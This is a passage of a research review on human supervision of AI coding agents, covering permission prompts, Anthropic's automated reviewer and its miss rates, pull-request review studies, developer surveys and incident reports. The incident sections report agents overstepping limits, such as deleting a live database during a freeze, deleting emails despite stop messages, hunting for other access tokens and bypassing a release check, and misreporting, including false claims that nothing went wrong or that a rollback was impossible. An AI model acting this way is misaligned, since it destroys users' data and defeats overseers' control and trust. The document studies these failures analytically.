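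The most common reason for interrupting an agent was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list doesn't include stopping a dangerous action, but the list is incomplete and some corrections may have been made for that purpose, so it doesn't show how often people interrupt to prevent harm. An interruption also has to arrive in time, which is easier when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach than when a command empties the invoice table almost at once.

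Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that such people may do harder tasks, which need more interruptions. Manual approval was the default, so part of the shift may also come from people finding the setting they wanted.

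Distinguishing better-aimed supervision from complacency would require searching a sample of auto-approved sessions for harmful actions, including those the user never reacted to, and counting how many the user stopped in time. If supervision improves with experience, experienced users should stop a larger share than newcomers and reserve auto-approve for places where the agent can't reach anything valuable. They should stop a smaller share, or react only after the damage, if they grow complacent. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would keep differences between light and heavy users from skewing the comparison.

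Some of the data for such a study is public. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions from 707 repositories, sorts users' objections into corrections, rejections and reports of failure. Researchers would still have to find the faults that users did not object to.

### The automated reviewer

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Neither rate shows how many bad requests users approved. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The gap suggests that people actually consider whether to approve a plan, but it doesn't measure attention, because a user can dislike a plan that is safe.

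Many users had also chosen to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Anthropic found that many of these rules, such as one that permits any Python program, in effect allowed everything.

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a second language model decides whether an action may run. This differs from auto-approve, where nothing reviews the action. Anthropic describes three steps:

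1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review, as do actions that the user's narrower rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because a developer can inspect and undo them later.
3. The reviewer judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the results of earlier commands, which could contain hostile instructions. More than twenty rules define what it should block, such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security or bypassing review. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then assesses whether the user authorised it. When the reviewer blocks an action, the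 agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through about nine of 52 real cases of overreach (17%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%.

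In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. Someone supervising an agent also has to distinguish between wanting a result and accepting every way of getting it.

When overreach is rare, even a low rate of wrongful blocks can mean that most blocked actions are harmless. If 10 actions in 10,000 are overreach, then at these error rates the reviewer would stop about 8 of them and 40 harmless ones. A supervisor who looked through the blocked actions could easily learn to approve them with little scrutiny.

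### People compared with the reviewer

There was no comparable human figure when Anthropic published the 17%, and a fair one couldn't have been calculated from the 52 cases. Those cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Actions that nobody noticed are missing, so the share that employees refused would overstate how good people are at detection.

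In August, Anthropic reported an experiment that measured human detection on a different set of commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Approval is meaningful only if the detection rate is clearly above one-half, and the testers' rate was far below that.

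The human testers would have added very little to the automated reviewer. The reviewer allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of those, or 5%. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. In this experiment at least, the commands the reviewer missed were also unusually hard for people to catch.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like habituation. But if the timing of the dangerous prompt wasn't random, people who click quickly could have been overrepresented among those who had already seen 50 prompts, which could also explain the drop.

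The testers did far worse than the participants in Yan's experiment, who refused 60% of overreach. But Yan's prompts were in plain language, and overreach was common. Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command among routine ones, which is closer to a developer's normal work. The test was less realistic in other ways, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the reviewer its default. I would be cautious about applying the 13.6% to a developer watching an agent near a live database, but the figure would have to be wrong by a large factor before most such developers did better than the reviewer.

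Usage records support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as involving serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. However, users chose their own mode, and people doing risky work may prefer manual approval. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

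Claude Code's auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions use it by default in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the coding tool Cursor has similarly made its automated reviewer the default for new users, and that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. About 7% of chats that use the reviewer interrupt the user at least once. Gomes and McPeak don't report how often it allows actions it should block.

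These defaults change how later records should be interpreted. The February figures describe people who had to opt out of manual approval, but many users now have to opt in to it. A user who never sees a permission prompt may therefore have decided to trust the agent, or may never have opened the settings.

### Expertise and success

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) asked which users get good results. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale, using three signals:

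- how precisely the user framed their directions;
- what they asked the agent to verify;
- whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user.

The rating applies to the task, so the same person can be an expert in one session and a novice in the next. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert by specifying the reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catching a month-end case it mishandles. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language rates as a beginner.

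The model also judged whether each session succeeded. It counted a session as a "verified success" if the user appeared to have achieved their aim and there was at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matched the task or the user's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if there was clear evidence of failure, such as an error, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

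| Outcome | Novices | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Failed after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

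These rates compare sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so gaining a working knowledge of the problem seems to help much more than going from there to mastery. The recovery figures are harder to interpret because experts and novices were probably stuck on different kinds of problem. Experts hit trouble less often, and their troubled sessions had about twice the estimated value of novices'.

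Occupation made little difference to success rates. In sessions that changed code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software workers, perhaps because they more often tell the agent it has done what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

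However, a session can count as a verified success even when the supervisor misses a fault. For example, an agent's invoice fix might pass the tests but block customers who order twice in a day. If the developer thanks the agent and saves the change, the session still counts as a verified success. In the gym experiment, everyone had to pass the required tests before handing in their work, so work containing the 43 missed silent defects would also have had hard evidence of success. A supervisor who spots such a defect and abandons the change could score worse than one who never notices it. The small gap between occupations therefore doesn't show that programming skill is unimportant for supervision. In the gym tasks, people who rated their Python skills higher fixed more silent defects.

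The ratings also overlap with the outcomes they are meant to explain. Asking the agent to run tests can raise a user's expertise rating, and a passing test then helps the session qualify as verified. A competent person may look confused in a session that goes badly for other reasons. Anthropic found that its model's classifications matched a stronger model's in a majority of sessions, but there could still be many disagreements, and two models can make the same mistake. Many sessions were too long and complex for human ratings to be a reliable check.

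In the study, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts therefore have more work to review each time the agent stops, though they may also be better able to judge it.

### Pull requests written by agents

Pull request records cover the last checkpoint, where somebody accepts the finished change. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of pull request in the same open-source projects over the same periods. The averages below combine its figures for contributors who had previously written different amounts of code for a project.

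| Who opened the pull request | Merged | Merged ones with no feedback from another person | Comments per merged one | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's own account | 55% | 2% | 3.3 | 2.4 days |
| A person working with an agent | 81% | 79% | 0.3 | 0.4 days |
| A person, with no agent identified | 83% | 20% | 2.8 | 3.1 days |

AI-written changes that a person submits merge much faster than changes made without an agent, and with far fewer comments. Those that an agent submits merge only somewhat faster and draw slightly more comments. One likely reason for the difference is where the checking happens. When an agent opens a pull request, the person who requested the work has to respond on the public site, which leaves a record. A developer who works with an agent on a laptop may read the whole diff before submitting it, and nobody else can see that. The 79% therefore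 doesn't show that nobody read those changes.

The contrast was sharpest among people with no earlier code in the project. They received no outside feedback on 87% of their merged AI-assisted changes, compared with 23% of changes made without an agent. Gao and colleagues suspect that people gave agents the easy tasks. The researchers didn't link usernames belonging to the same person, so some apparent newcomers may have been established developers.

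Comparing different projects can also mislead. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of AI-written pull requests received no review. But in projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the AI-written ones and 35% of the human-written ones went unreviewed. Their counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind. However, 26% of people's comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

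Differences between contributors may explain much of the remaining gap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that AI-written changes in open-source AI projects were less likely to get human review, but weighting the results by contributor removed the difference. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and human-written changes. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that the submitter's characteristics were the strongest predictors of whether a pull request merged, for both human-written and AI-written code.

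At one company, reviewers gave AI-written changes more attention. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. Over the study period, however, the share of all pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed stable, which is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't reflect defects that nobody has found yet. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code.

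Few of these studies follow individual reviewers. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during seven months of 2025. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the share that ended in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes weren't getting smaller either.

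Reviewers who trusted the code more only because it had improved would also have reason to inspect it less closely, because checking is worth less when faults are rarer. Better code also gives even a careful reviewer less to comment on. Yu and colleagues think such reviewers would have kept inspecting the code as closely, so they consider habituation the best explanation. Comments are also a crude measure of attention, since half of those on agent-written changes have 11 words or fewer, according to *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026).

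Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code was improving. They suggest that teams show reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside the defects later found in the changes they approved. A team that kept these records for a year could see whether its reviewers had learned which changes to trust or had stopped checking the code.

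## What developers say they do

Records show that a developer approved a pull request, but not whether they read the code, ran it or only glanced at a summary. Researchers can ask developers what they did, though developers may misremember or overstate how careful they are.

### Four forms of oversight

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked, and most had programmed for more than seven years. All used agents at work at least weekly. The researchers sorted what these developers did into four forms of oversight, partly because their interview questions covered the time before, during and after an agent's work. They didn't measure anyone's skill, so the skills below are inferences from what the developers found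 difficult.

Some developers set limits beforehand through the agent's settings and a file of standing instructions. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others left the defaults alone, and one used an agent that another team had set up, without knowing which model it ran on. To set good limits, a developer has to imagine failures that haven't happened yet and have the technical knowledge to tell which limits the software enforces and which the agent might ignore.

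In joint planning, the developer and the agent agree on an approach before the agent writes code. Developers also split large tasks into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves. They struggled most with judging how much to spell out. One developer gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may write a program that always stops at T, even though the developer wanted to be able to adjust the length of the stop. Planning well therefore takes domain expertise, to know which unstated requirements matter, and experience with what agents tend to get wrong.

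The developers rarely monitored the agent as it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, probably because they gave it small tasks that often took under a minute. Those who noticed trouble relied on rough signs, such as an unusually long run. One had found that correcting an agent halfway didn't work, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. To monitor an agent, a person must be able to predict what its next command will do and notice early when it departs from the plan.

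The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterward, by reading diffs, running tests or asking another AI model to check it. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size because the agent had written the code. Every correction meant another full review, since the agent might have changed something elsewhere. This form of supervision takes skill in reading code, designing tests and choosing what to examine closely.

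### Shortcuts

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that these developers used in later review:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, function names or diagrams for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to limited time, not laziness. That is fair, but some are much safer than others. Relying on a well-designed test is safer than relying on the agent's plan, because the test gives a different result if the work is faulty. The agent writes the plan before doing the work, so the plan can't show whether the agent did the work correctly.

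Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the riskiest shortcut, because that is where the supervisor is least able to notice a mistake. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but two agents can make the same mistake.

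Seventeen interviews can't show how common these shortcuts are or how many faults they let through. Agents have improved a lot since mid-2025, and people now give them longer tasks, so the finding about live monitoring may be out of date.

### Careful with code, but not always with actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They asked each developer about both reviewing code and approving actions. They discarded most of the 583 submissions they received, mainly because people had finished implausibly fast.

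About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, runs from 19 percentage points lower for the careful reviewers to 7 points higher. Developers who review code carefully may therefore be somewhat more careful about actions too, but many of them said they often approved some types without close review.

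The 61% may be less worrying than it sounds, because it would include someone who approves web searches without close review but studies every destructive command. Approving a familiar, harmless action quickly can be sensible. For single types of action, the share of all developers who often approved without close review ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet or connected tools.

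These habits seem to cluster in the same people. Given how common each habit was, at least 84% of developers would have had one or more if the habits were independent, but only 64% did. The autonomy that developers reported giving their agents depended more on the developer than on the activity, such as testing or planning. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation, and differences between activities explained 2%. Most of the rest could be individual preferences about particular activities, or noise.

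**Diffs and actions.** Developers who inspected diffs reported more care with four of the seven types of action:

- reading passwords and other sensitive files;
- using personal, customer or confidential data;
- changing deployment, database or production settings;
- running destructive or privileged commands.

The associations were moderate. If we picked one diff inspector and one other developer at random, the inspector would be more likely to be the more careful of the two, by 25 to 33 percentage points depending on the action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. Perhaps people who like to check things also tend both to inspect diffs and to be careful in other ways.

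Developers who gave agents more autonomy also reported scrutinizing the agents' requests less. This was true for 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action that the researchers tested. The researchers found no sign that these developers compensated with other safeguards, such as restricting what the agents could access.

**Awareness of incidents.** Knowing about the dangers evidently isn't enough to make developers check what agents do. Most developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

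Wu and colleagues questioned everyone only once, so they can't tell which came first or whether hearing about incidents makes people careless and reading diffs makes them careful. A developer might learn about incidents because a careless approval caused one. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more, although the link with incidents remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who know more about security may also have a stricter idea of "close review" and so admit more readily that they fall short of it.

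Product settings could also distort the comparisons. One developer might let all harmless commands run automatically and study the few remaining prompts, while another gets a prompt for every command and clicks through the harmless ones. They could be equally safe, but only the second would report approving actions without close review. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about pre-approved commands.

### Less work, but harder supervision

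In the same survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Understanding code they hadn't written ranked as the most demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say this, as one would expect from the research on complacency.

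Developers mostly stepped in to correct the agent's direction. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task. About half had stepped in because it changed more than they asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Such commands may be rare, or people may not notice them.

Only a fifth of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions. Without a log, a developer who approved a bad command may never discover the mistake or learn from it.

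### How people say they answer permission prompts

Salerno and colleagues asked more directly about permission prompts. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. People could choose more than one answer, and many described a mixture of habits.

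Developers' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Salerno and colleagues asked the same group about permissions, 70.1% said they paid close attention to them. So at least 22% said they paid close attention but did not say they read the requests carefully. Neither figure measures how many bad requests these people would refuse. In the laboratory, too, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a fault.

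Practitioners said they paid more attention to riskier requests. About three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This approach is sensible, but it depends on recognizing which requests are risky. For example, nearly all practitioners (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, although an agent that can read a password file may be able to send the passwords elsewhere.

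Time pressure could override these habits. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a feature said they would read nothing, test the result and release it. A third of the survey group said they had become less careful over time. This could be habituation, but they may also have learned that most requests are harmless.

In the survey, 73% of respondents said they fully understood what their agent was doing, but 63% had doubted whether its actions matched its description of them, so at least a third must have reported both. Almost half of the interviewees, however, described their understanding as partial or absent, perhaps because a conversation gives people more time to notice what they don't know.

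One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while it was debugging. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, but it also changed others. Refusing a request or limiting a task in words may not be enough, so a supervisor also has to check what the agent did next.

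### What reviewers say about AI-written pull requests

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners to compare how they review pull requests written by people and by AI. Most (65%) said they initially trust the AI-written ones less, 24% said equally and 11% said more.

| Reviewers' answers | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 53% | 16% |
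| Usually approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 29% | 55% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19% | 44% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52% | 65% |
| Stop and ask for more information if ownership is unclear | 15% | 29% |

Reviewers said they used tests more often on AI-written code but were less willing to accept passing tests as a reason to approve it. Both can be true because a failing test is good evidence of a fault, but a passing test may have missed the important case.

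*Who Pays the Review Cost?* has the same authors and sample figures, so it appears to report other answers from the same survey rather than independent evidence. Reviewers said how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed all automated checks. Their caution depended on the type of change. For a refactoring, which reorganizes code without meaning to change what it does, 52% were likely to accept a person's version and 20% an AI's. The figures were 86% and 74% for simple clean-up, and 8% and 5% for security-sensitive code.

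The survey may exaggerate these differences. The question about human-written code always came first, which invited people to contrast the two. The wording of the questions about accepting changes also differed slightly between the versions.

Reviewers also may not act as their survey answers suggest. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision, and labelling it as AI-written had no detectable effect on their decisions. Public records show many AI-written changes merging without any visible human review. This can happen even when reviewers report distrust, because a survey of reviewers can't cover pull requests that nobody reviews. Reported distrust is therefore weak evidence that a team's checks are strict.

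### Should people still read diffs?

Developers disagree about whether supervisors should keep reading the code or judge tests and other evidence instead. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce.

One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues proposed treating the source code as a "complete black box". People would take full responsibility for the tests and make sure the specification captured everything the product's designers wanted. If the agent's code passed, nobody would need to look at it. When the requirements changed, people would update the tests and the agent would write the code again.

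There is a good case for this, because reading time grows with the amount of code, and agents produce a lot of it. Tests can run again within minutes of each correction, whereas a reader has to start over. Readers can also miss faults that a simple test would expose, as the gym experiment showed.

Another developer in the same interviews reads and approves every line, because colleagues make decisions that rely on this person knowing exactly how the code works. Knowing only that it passed the tests would not be enough. Reading also reveals problems that nobody thought to test for. Suppose the invoice fix works but also writes each customer's email address to a log file. Every invoice test would pass, but a reader might notice the extra line. Tests also rarely show that code is becoming needlessly complicated, and 65% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues had noticed their code becoming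 more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. A supervisor who stops reading also gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge the agent's next plan or write a good test.

The argument for tests depends heavily on their capturing everything people want. If nobody remembers that customers can order twice in a day, the rule will be missing from the specification, the tests and the code. Reading the diff won't reveal the omission either unless the reader knows the rule, so both approaches need domain expertise.

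The dispute also depends on whether readers find faults the tests miss. Suppose tests catch 80 of 100 faults. If readers catch 30% of the other 20, they find six more, which may be well worth the time in a payment system. If they notice only faults the tests already caught, they add nothing. Readers may find more of the missed faults if someone tells them what kind to look for, as in the experiment on security reviews.

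These studies didn't compare the two approaches directly, but together they support testing what the code does and reading it for what tests are likely to miss, such as security flaws, mishandled data and changes nobody requested. Reading every line is easiest to justify where faults would have serious consequences or colleagues depend on someone understanding the code, and may not be worth doing for a throwaway prototype. Either way, somebody still has to check the agent's commands separately.

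## What incident reports show

Incident reports describe what happened when a checkpoint failed or didn't exist. To learn about supervision from them, we can ask what the supervisor saw, what they could have found out, which skill would have helped, and whether any skill would have been enough. Few of them answer all four questions, because people usually write incident reports to warn others or get a bug fixed.

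### 290 reports of misused files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage.

A reported incident could have several causes. The language model contributed to 168 incidents, and the software that runs its commands and enforces limits contributed to 218. User review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the request. At least 6 incidents therefore involved both problems.

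More careful reading would probably have prevented few of these 105 cases, because the agent either didn't ask the user for approval or showed a prompt that lacked the necessary information. Preventing the auto-approved cases mostly required judging when it was safe to let an agent run unwatched. One Cursor user turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A backup would have limited the loss, and a user can make one without being able to read commands.

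Supervisors also can't rely on an agent to tell them about damage. In reports of harm or attacks that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. One wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder, where a diff wouldn't show it. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved losses that nobody could fully recover.

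These counts don't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from. Averted disasters are mostly missing, since a developer who refuses a dangerous command has little reason to report it. Unnoticed data thefts are missing too. Zhong and colleagues also excluded cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, which removes some of the supervisors' own mistakes.

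The 80 auto-approved cases are not enough to show that auto-approve is especially dangerous. They make up 28% of the reports, but by June 2026 a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. If that share were typical of all the products and years in the reports, auto-approve would appear in them about as often as in ordinary use. The comparison is very rough, because some users may have had auto-approve on without mentioning it.

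### Short commands that can do almost anything

One of the uninformative prompts asked the user to approve this command:

`python3 setup.py`

A command to run `setup.py` carries out the instructions in that file, usually with the same access to files as the developer. The approval prompt shows the file's name but not its contents. The file might install a package or delete the developer's documents. It can also start other programs or download more instructions, and the agent may have rewritten it since the developer last looked. A developer who approves the command therefore approves whatever the file contains when it runs.

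Many routine commands can run code that the approval prompt doesn't show. For example, `cargo build`, which turns code in the language Rust into a working program, can run scripts from the outside packages a project uses. Zhong and colleagues describe how a malicious package could use such a script to read a developer's private login key while the prompt showed only an ordinary build.

A supervisor who recognizes this type of command can read a short script before it runs. But nobody can read every script in hundreds of packages before each build, so the practical safeguard is to run the build in a sandbox that contains nothing valuable.

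Other commands are visibly dangerous to someone who knows the notation. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's entire home folder, because an unquoted tilde stands for that folder. A user who knew this convention and saw the command before it ran could have prevented the deletion.

A harmless request can also produce an approval prompt that is hard to read. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in one file, the prompt showed a script that checked for the file, edited it and searched for the result. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command for editing files, which could let Codex edit other files later without asking.

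Researchers at the security company Checkmarx have shown that some approval dialogs can misdescribe the action, and a supervisor cannot detect this by reading the dialog carefully.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building by describing it to the agent. Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was on the ninth day of his experiment. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted it during a freeze on changes, despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

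SaaStr's account mentions no request to approve the deletion, and Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered it afterwards. Skill at judging approval requests would therefore not have helped.

The agent's test version of the app and the live version shared one database. Lemkin could have found this out by adding an invented company to the test version and checking whether it appeared in the live one. This takes little programming knowledge, but the supervisor has to suspect that the two versions might be connected, and SaaStr says it never thought of this possibility.

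Knowing about the shared database would have helped only if Lemkin had then moved the real data out of the agent's reach or kept a separate backup. Repeating the instruction couldn't enforce the freeze, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce one.

Skill could have helped more after the deletion than before it. The agent wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin recovered the data, and told Fortune (2025) that if he had known more about AI, he could not have prevented the deletion but would have challenged the agent's statement about the loss. A supervisor should check such a statement against the documentation before giving up on the data or trying a risky repair.

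Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones and restricting the agent to the test database by default. This protects customers who would never have thought to ask for the separation. But SaaStr doubted that another new feature, a planning-only mode, would enforce a freeze.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. OpenClaw is a general assistant, but it handled the emails by running commands, as a coding agent would. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that her instructions included "don't action until I tell you to".

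The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue could see its commands in a chat, including one labelled "Nuclear option" that would delete everything older than 15 February except messages on a keep list. Yue asked what was happening at 6:00 pm and told the agent to stop in each of the next three minutes, but it continued. Yue then ran to the computer hosting the agent and shut it down. By then the agent had deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

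Yue noticed the danger and tried to stop it, but the messages had no effect. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, Yue lacked causal power.

According to Yue, the large inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the record of a long session to make room for more, and this removed the instruction to wait. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue calls the incident a "rookie mistake" and blames overconfidence after those tests. But Yue had also tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files and wasn't sure whether one remained, so compaction is a likely but unconfirmed cause.

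Of the 290 reports, 28 involved instructions lost through compaction and 38 involved instructions the model ignored. A supervisor who knew about compaction would see that testing the agent on a small inbox can't show whether compaction will lose instructions. They could first test the agent on a copy of a large inbox, and check that they could stop it from their phone.

Even that might miss a rare failure. Giving the agent permission to read emails but not delete them would have been safer, if the connection allowed it. After the incident, OpenClaw saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting. But that rule is only another written instruction, and Yan notes of this case that a written instruction isn't necessarily an enforced boundary.

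Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that the researcher Kate Crawford asked how anyone can delegate safely if a safety specialist at Meta had this much trouble. The case shows that expertise in AI research isn't enough. It is weaker evidence about whether skill in supervising agents would help, because knowing how to train a safe model is different from knowing how to restrict an email account.

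### Anthropic's internal incidents

Companies that log their own agents' mistakes can include near misses that would never become public. Anthropic keeps such a log and has published examples adapted from it. The last column of the table below is an inference about what a supervisor would have to notice in the command.

| Situation | What the agent did | What the supervisor would have to notice |
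|---|---|---|
| An employee asked it to "clean up old branches" | Issued a command to delete branches on a shared server | Colleagues may still need them |
| An employee asked it to "cancel my job" | Chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | The job may belong to someone else |
| A login failed | Searched settings and files for other access tokens | The tokens may be intended for another task |
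| A safety check stopped a software release | Tried again with an option that skips the check | The added option |

A branch is a separate line of work in a repository that can exist on a developer's own computer, on a shared server or in both places. The employee who asked for a cleanup may have meant only the local branches. Someone who knew Git well could have asked for a list first, or named the branches to delete. From a prompt that showed the command, they could also have seen that it affected the shared server. Skill could therefore well have been enough to prevent the incident.

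Anthropic doesn't say whether the employees were asked to approve these actions, so they may have approved them carelessly or had no chance to refuse. In most of the examples, the supervisor also needed to know things the command might not show, such as who owned a job.

The log also includes an attempt to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. Anthropic doesn't say what the supervisor saw or how the attempt ended. As with the command to empty the invoice table, the supervisor would have needed to check which database the agent was using. Without credentials for the production database, the agent's attempt would have failed even if the supervisor had approved it.

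Anthropic attributes these incidents to agents taking initiative in ways users hadn't intended. It built its automated reviewer partly to block such actions, although the reviewer misses some.

### Did Amazon require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes?

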